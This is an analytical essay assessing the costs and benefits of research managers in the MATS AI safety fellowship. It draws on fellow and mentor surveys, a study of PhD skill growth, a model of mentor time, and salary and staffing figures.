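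The grant money someone considers equivalent to a service can also be much more than they would pay for it. Bye's clients valued four sessions at an average of $6,857 in grant money, but only $774 of their own money. Fewer people answered the question about their own money, so some of the difference may come from who responded. Still, a ninefold gap is a good reason not to assume that the median MATS fellow would have spent $1,000 on research management. Many fellows were students and might not have had $1,000 to spend.

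How a survey reaches people can also change its results. Bye's usual client survey gave her an NPS of +36, but her coaching scored +9 in a separate annual survey sent to her email list and some former clients. Her response rate also fell from 81% of clients who started in 2018 to 43% of those who started in 2020. If a change in who answers can move an NPS by 27 points, the five-point difference between MATS's two services means very little.

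The winter survey had an 89% response rate, higher than most. Its age is a bigger concern, because the research manager role was new then and has changed since. Fellows might now rate the support higher or lower.

### Ratings, research and careers

One reader of the Drew and colleagues report questioned whether ratings were the right thing to measure. The reader expected most of MATS's impact to come from the best one to three pieces of research and the best one to five fellows. Before donating, this person would care much more about whether the research was good and whether the program was producing people who would have a large impact than about average survey ratings.

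MATS largely agreed. It found it plausible that a handful of fellows accounted for most of the impact, but said their research and careers were hard to evaluate until 3 to 12 months after the program. It also cared more about training researchers than about what they produced during the main phase. Some mentors encourage fellows to change projects often to develop better judgment, so immediate output is a poor measure of how much they have learned.

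The reader replied that early research is still a good sign of later ability, and that a cohort with no useful original work would be a reason to reconsider the program. This seems right for the program as a whole, but it is less helpful for judging research managers, because a fellow may produce a good paper by carrying out a project the mentor had already worked out.

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents were working on AI alignment, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. That result can't be credited to research managers, because these alumni attended MATS before it had any.

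If a few fellows account for most of the impact, the median gain of ten hours matters little compared with what research managers do for the best five people in a cohort. Those people may be like the experienced researcher who didn't need the meetings, in which case research managers add less than the averages suggest. Or one of them may be close to burning out in week six, and keeping that person in the field could be worth more than all 1,200 reported hours. The surveys don't show which is true because they don't connect the value of research management to what fellows later achieved.

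### Skill growth in biology labs

Research on PhD students is a stronger test of layered supervision because it doesn't rely on students to judge their own progress. In *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development*, Feldon, Litson and colleagues followed 336 students in the biological sciences at 53 American universities for four years. Each year, the students submitted a piece of research writing that nobody else had edited. Two blinded raters scored it on 12 skills, such as designing experiments, analyzing data and recognizing a study's limitations.

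The students also reported who took part in lab activities, including discussions of current ideas in the field. Feldon and colleagues tested whether the answers from the second year, when students had joined a permanent lab, predicted how their skills developed. About 35% of the students improved steadily over the four years. The odds of being in this group were 4.2 times as high for students whose postdocs (recent PhD graduates who usually work in a senior scientist's lab) took part in lab discussions. Having senior PhD students in the discussions also predicted improvement between the third and fourth years.

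Neither the faculty adviser's activities in the lab nor the mere presence of postdocs predicted either kind of improvement, so postdocs seem to help by talking about the science with students.

An odds ratio of 4.2 is a smaller effect than it may sound. If 25% of students improved steadily in labs where postdocs stayed out of discussions, the ratio implies that about 58% did in labs where postdocs joined in, a little more than twice the share. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.59 to 11.10, so the 58% could be anywhere from 35% to 79%.

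The study was observational, so the postdocs may not have caused the improvement. A lab where postdocs discuss ideas with first- and second-year students may also have better funding, a friendlier atmosphere or stronger students. Scores were missing for 31% of students in the first year and 57% in the fourth. Feldon and colleagues tested 78 possible predictors. They corrected for the number of tests, but the few predictors that stand out from such a long list often look weaker in later studies.

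The result for advisers is easy to overinterpret. Students only ticked whether their adviser took part in an activity, so if nearly all advisers did, the study could hardly have detected a benefit. The questions about the quality of faculty support were about the program's faculty in general, so the answers may not reflect how excellent or terrible a student's own adviser was. Advisers also choose the postdocs and influence how people in the lab talk to each other.

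Even if the postdocs did cause the improvement, research managers might not have the same effect. A postdoc has a PhD, usually in a related subject, and works in the same lab as the student for months or years. When an experiment fails, the postdoc may have seen the same failure before and can show the student what to do. A typical research manager meets the fellow for half an hour a week and may never have worked in the fellow's field.

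The roles of postdocs and research managers do overlap. In interviews with 82 of the students, almost half described postdocs as valued mentors and teachers. Students most often mentioned hands-on instruction in the lab (18 students), while 17 mentioned professional and academic feedback and 13 mentioned personal or emotional support. Research managers regularly give such feedback and support, but they teach people to run experiments much less often. The study didn't test whether weekly goals or help with planning improve research skills.

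The findings apply more directly to people in fellowships who discuss the research itself with fellows and are a few years ahead of them. Examples are ERA's managers, many of whom are active researchers, and the postdoc or PhD student who gives weekly feedback in MATS's pandemic defense stream. But a fellowship lasts only about ten weeks, while Feldon and colleagues measured the benefit over years.

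## Do research managers save mentors time, and at what cost?

A research manager who teaches fellows little about research could still be worth employing if the manager frees mentors to supervise more people. MATS made this argument after its Winter 2023-24 program, reasoning that research management reduces the time each fellow needs from a mentor, so a mentor with limited time should be able to take more fellows. Filan, one of MATS's senior research managers, sees the same benefit for the whole field.

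### A model of a mentor's week

Suppose a mentor has H hours a week for fellows. Each fellow needs r hours of research guidance, which only the mentor can give, and s hours of other support, such as help with planning and deadlines. Without a research manager, the mentor can take H / (r + s) fellows.

If a research manager takes over the other support, the mentor saves s hours per fellow but spends c hours per fellow reading reports and talking to the research manager. The mentor can then take H / (r + c) fellows, which is more than before only if c is smaller than s.

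If a mentor has six hours a week and r is 1.5, s is 0.5 and c is 0.1, the mentor's capacity rises by 25%, from 6 / 2.0 = 3 fellows to 6 / 1.6 = 3.75. These inputs are invented, though two hours per fellow (r + s) matches the median that fellows reported in Winter 2023-24.

The 1.2 hours this mentor saves each week are three-quarters of the time a fourth fellow would need. The mentor could keep three fellows and spend the saved time on research, or take a fourth by either working 24 minutes longer each week or giving each fellow six minutes less guidance.

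The result depends heavily on what the mentor was doing before. The table keeps the mentor's six hours fixed and changes the other numbers.

| Situation | Mentor hours per fellow, without and with a research manager | Fellows, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 2.0 and 1.6 | 3 and 3.75 |
| Reports and talks take the mentor no time | 2.0 and 1.5 | 3 and 4 |
| Reports and talks take half an hour per fellow | 2.0 and 2.0 | 3 and 3 |
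| The mentor never gave the other support | 1.5 and 1.6 | 4 and 3.75 |
| The same, but better-prepared meetings save 0.2 hours of guidance | 1.5 and 1.4 | 4 and 4.3 |

Six minutes per fellow may be too low for c. MATS's advertisement for winter 2024-25 described research managers meeting weekly with both fellows and mentors. A half-hour meeting about three fellows takes ten minutes of the mentor's time per fellow. If the mentor has only one fellow, it would use up the entire half hour that the research manager saves, so a short written update would make more sense.

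Mentors who never gave the other support are probably common. 57% of mentors would probably not have spent the extra time themselves, while 36% answered "probably yes" and 7% "almost certainly yes", which most likely correspond to eight, five and one of 14 mentors. For the eight, a research manager had little work to take over and added a report to read. Their fellows benefited from support they would otherwise have gone without, but that doesn't free the mentors to take on more fellows.

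A research manager can still save such a mentor time by making research meetings shorter. If a fellow arrives knowing which decision they need from the mentor, 90 minutes of guidance might shrink to 80. Perez's enthusiasm for his reports suggests that reports can also replace part of a meeting.

### What mentors reported

Around 15 mentors answered MATS's questions about research management that winter.

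| Measure | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of recommending research management, out of 10 | 7.7 | Not stated |
| Value of time spent with the research manager, out of 10 | 7.3 | Not stated |
| Grant equivalent | $5,900 | $3,000 |
| Extra amount accomplished during the program | 12% | 10% |
| Productive hours gained in ten weeks | 8.9 | 4.0 |

The mentors' net promoter score was +7, well below the fellows' +23, although the two groups' average scores were almost the same. With about 15 mentors responding, +7 means one more mentor gave a 9 or 10 than gave a 6 or below, so one different answer could have brought the score to zero.

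The rating of 7.3 is better evidence of whether research managers waste mentors' time. On that scale, 5 meant that time with the research manager was about as valuable as whatever the mentor would otherwise have done, and 10 meant it was at least ten times as valuable. The average mentor therefore thought the time was well spent.

Mentors gained little time. The median gain was 4.0 hours over ten weeks, or 24 minutes a week across all of a mentor's fellows. At two hours a week per fellow, that is a fifth of the time needed to supervise one more fellow.

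The total is more encouraging, since mentors reported gaining about 130 hours between them, or 13 hours a week. That would support six more fellows at the median of two hours a week each, or four at the mean of three. If these mentors had the cohort's average of 2.7 fellows each, they had about 40 in all, so the increase would be between 10% and 16%.

But most of the gain went to seven of the 15 mentors. The other eight gained at most 32 hours between them, which leaves at least 98 hours for the seven, an average of at least 14 hours each, or 1.4 hours a week. With that much extra time, some of the seven could probably have taken another fellow. A program that wants its existing mentors to take more fellows should find out which mentors gained the most and what their research managers did for them.

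### Hours gained and hours saved

MATS asked mentors about productive hours gained, which can be more or less than the hours saved. A mentor who saves half an hour by no longer explaining the program's deadlines might spend it reading the same fellow's draft more carefully. That mentor may report no gain, because the total time spent on the fellow hasn't changed. Another mentor might spend as long with fellows as before and still report a gain, because the fellows interrupt less and the mentor gets more done.

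Mentors also seem to have valued things that hours don't measure. Some reported no extra hours but still gave research management a positive grant equivalent. Those who did report a gain valued it at an average of $690 per hour, compared with $160 for fellows. At that rate, a 2,000-hour working year would be worth about $1.4 million. MATS suggested that mentors have better-paid jobs than fellows or value their own productivity more highly. Both may be true, but mentors were probably also counting benefits other than the hours they gained.

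Much of the rest was probably information, including early warning of problems. One mentor said fellows sometimes arrived with a sensible plan for the rest of the program. Another said the research manager had given the fellows' projects a structure that the mentor "didn't quite have the ability or time for".

Good information from a research manager can also take up more of a mentor's time. This probably happened to the mentor who replaced group meetings with individual ones after the research manager passed on fellows' feedback. With three fellows, for example, replacing a one-hour weekly group meeting with three half-hour individual ones would add 30 minutes a week. In the model this looks like a failure, because the mentor can take fewer fellows. But the fellows had asked for the change, and the mentor credited the research manager with improving the meetings by 25% to 50%.

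### Have mentors taken more fellows?

Research managers could have done little to increase the number of fellows in Winter 2023-24, because MATS was short of money. Only some mentors got the maximum number of fellows they had asked for, though two got more. MATS expected research management to raise the number of fellows per mentor in later, better-funded cohorts, when more mentors would reach their limits.

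The number of fellows per mentor has so far fallen rather than risen, from 4.0 in the last cohort before research management to 1.2 in the plans for Summer 2026. In February 2026, Kidd gave rougher figures of more than 100 fellows and more than 50 mentors per cohort, which would be about two fellows per mentor, still fewer than before.

This doesn't prove that research managers save no time, because many mentors now share fellows within a team and MATS has recruited a much wider range of mentors. Research managers may also have allowed people to mentor who would otherwise be too busy. In the example above, someone with 1.6 hours a week could take a fellow only with a research manager's help. The extra capacity would then appear as more mentors with few fellows each. That fits MATS's growth, but more money and a better reputation could also explain it. MATS could test this by asking mentors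 whether they would have declined, or taken fewer fellows, without a research manager.

MATS alumni generally got less from mentors with little time, so relying on very busy mentors has a drawback. If a program cuts research guidance (r in the model) because it has research managers, its calculated capacity can rise while each fellow learns less.

Experience can also help a mentor supervise more people. Mentors in MATS's Winter 2023-24 program estimated that it had improved their mentoring ability by 18% on average. One expected to take two or three interns that summer at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, but might have felt confident taking only one or two without MATS. Mentors named mentoring experience among the program's benefits more often than most others, and they get less of it if someone else handles every late draft and every quarrel between teammates.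 MATS now lists supporting mentors in people management among the things a research manager can do, which might preserve some of that practice.

### What research managers are paid

Pay has risen a good deal. The table starts with the coaching role that SERI MATS (now MATS) advertised in 2023, before it had research managers. The autumn 2025 figures come from MATS's *Research Manager (Berkeley, London)*. All figures are for Berkeley.

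| Advertisement | Role | Pay | Ten weeks at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERI MATS, summer 2023 | Scholar Support Specialist | $35 to $60 an hour | $14,000 to $24,000 |
| MATS, winter 2024-25 | Research manager | $44 to $62 an hour | $17,600 to $24,800 |
| MATS, April 2025 | Research manager | $48 to $82 an hour | $19,200 to $32,800 |
| MATS, autumn 2025 | Research manager | $130,000 to $200,000 a year | $25,000 to $38,500 |
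| MATS, March 2026 | Senior research manager | $160,000 to $200,000 a year | $30,800 to $38,500 |
| MATS, October 2026 | Research manager | $130,000 to $180,000 a year | $25,000 to $34,600 |

In London, the October 2026 salary range is £85,000 to £130,000. MATS also pays for medical insurance, weekday meals and office space, so each person costs more than their salary.

### Was it worth the money in Winter 2023-24?

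Fellows' grant equivalents for that winter add up to $95,810 and mentors' to $88,000, or about $184,000 together. MATS didn't say how many research managers it employed, but it had used five coaches the summer before. At Filan's ratio of six fellows per research manager, the 52 or so fellows who reported meeting a research manager would have needed nine.

The next table uses the pay advertised a year later, for winter 2024-25, which may be slightly too high. The advertised job also included up to 10 to 15 hours a week of "special projects" such as selecting applicants, coordinating workshops and evaluating the program, so the last column counts only 30 hours of a 40-hour week.

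| Research managers | Pay for ten weeks | Pay for supervision only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $88,000 to $124,000 | $66,000 to $93,000 |
| 7 | $123,000 to $174,000 | $92,000 to $130,000 |
| 9 | $158,000 to $223,000 | $119,000 to $167,000 |

The $184,000 is well above the pay of five research managers. It roughly equals the full pay of nine and is somewhat more than the share of that pay that covers supervision.

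Assuming ten weeks of work understates the cost, though. For winter 2024-25, MATS hired research managers from December 9 to April 11 with a week off, which is 17 working weeks. At that length, each costs $29,900 to $42,200, and five cost $150,000 to $211,000. Some of the additional weeks go to useful work on other parts of the program, but MATS can't easily hire good people for only the ten weeks when fellows need them. Some supervision also continues after fellows leave. ERA's managers spent another one or two hours per fellow commenting on final work after the 2023 program.

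The $184,000 figure is also unreliable. At least $64,000 of the mentors' share came from seven people. Mentors and fellows might have paid far less than these sums, as Bye's clients would have. A fellow and a mentor may both have counted the same benefit, such as a week saved by dropping a bad experiment.

Other omissions make the figure too low. Some mentors with research managers may not have answered the survey, and the total doesn't count the benefit to MATS of learning from research managers which projects are in trouble. It also leaves out the people the research is meant to protect, who would receive most of the benefit if research management makes an important safety result more likely.

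### Staffing now

In November 2026, MATS's staff page described 28 people as research managers, including one senior research manager. Three more people listed among them had no title in their profiles. MATS's London team had two research managers during the spring 2024 extension.

With roughly 100 fellows in a main phase and 70 to 80 in an extension cohort, MATS has about six fellows per research manager. When two extension cohorts overlap completely, this rises to eight or nine. Individual caseloads will vary, especially since senior research managers also lead teams.

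Other programs assign more fellows to each research manager. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* assumes one research manager for 15 to 20 fellows in five groups. The fellows in each group share a mentor, so the research manager has only five mentors to keep informed. At MATS, six fellows may have six different mentors, and the research manager has to learn what each mentor wants.

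At the pay advertised in October 2026, a research manager with six fellows costs $4,200 to $5,800 per fellow over ten weeks, or $3,100 to $4,300 if only 30 of the 40 hours a week are counted. In Winter 2023-24, fellows who met a research manager valued the support at a little over $1,800 on average. Mentors valued it at $5,900 on average, which is about $2,200 per fellow when divided among 2.7 fellows. Together, these valuations come to about $4,000 per fellow. By those old valuations, research management would now roughly pay for itself if the other ten hours a week are worth their cost, and would probably fall short if they aren't.

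The support may have improved since then. Filan reported that fellows now estimate they get 18% more done because of research management, up from a mean of 14% in that first winter. He calculated that a research manager with six fellows adds about as much as an average fellow accomplishes. He thought it plausible, but not obvious, that the estimates could be taken at face value.

Kidd put the cost of an additional fellow in 2026 at $40,800, which may already include some research management. A research manager's salary for ten weeks is less than that, and the research manager takes up far less mentor time than another fellow would. But if the true gain is closer to the first winter's median of 10%, six fellows together gain only 0.6 of a fellow's work, and the advantage mostly disappears. An additional fellow might also spend a career in AI safety, which a fellowship may value more than the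 same amount of work spread over six people it has already admitted.

### The cost of coordination and other work

Each research manager adds to the number of people who have to keep each other informed. A fellow's problem may pass from the research manager to the mentor, a senior research manager and a director. Research management also costs more than the salary of the person who meets the fellow, because senior research managers have to be paid too. If leading a team of four were a senior research manager's whole job, a salary of $160,000 would add $40,000 a year to the cost of each person in the team. The real addition is smaller because senior research managers usually do other work as well.

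Coaching fellows also takes research managers away from internal projects that may be among their most useful work. Holmes found these projects less rewarding than working with fellows, but wrote in *About my Job* that some were potentially more impactful. In *What I like about MATS and research management*, a research manager in London went further, and thought that helping to shape MATS's growth was the highest-impact thing to do there, ahead of coaching fellows. Both had reason to care about coaching, so their opinion deserves some weight.

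Some research managers have moved into such work permanently. MATS's chief of staff, interim scientific director and head of its Residency program are all former research managers. Hiring research managers evidently gives MATS a supply of people who know the program well, but each promotion leaves fellows with one fewer experienced research manager.

The field may lose little research by employing research managers. Filan had decided against a research career before taking the job, and the London research manager doesn't enjoy doing research. The loss is greater when a research manager would otherwise be running experiments or mentoring fellows directly, and MATS's preference for research experience makes it more likely to hire such people. Other employers want such people too. Holmes, for example, left MATS to continue in research management at the UK's AI Security Institute.
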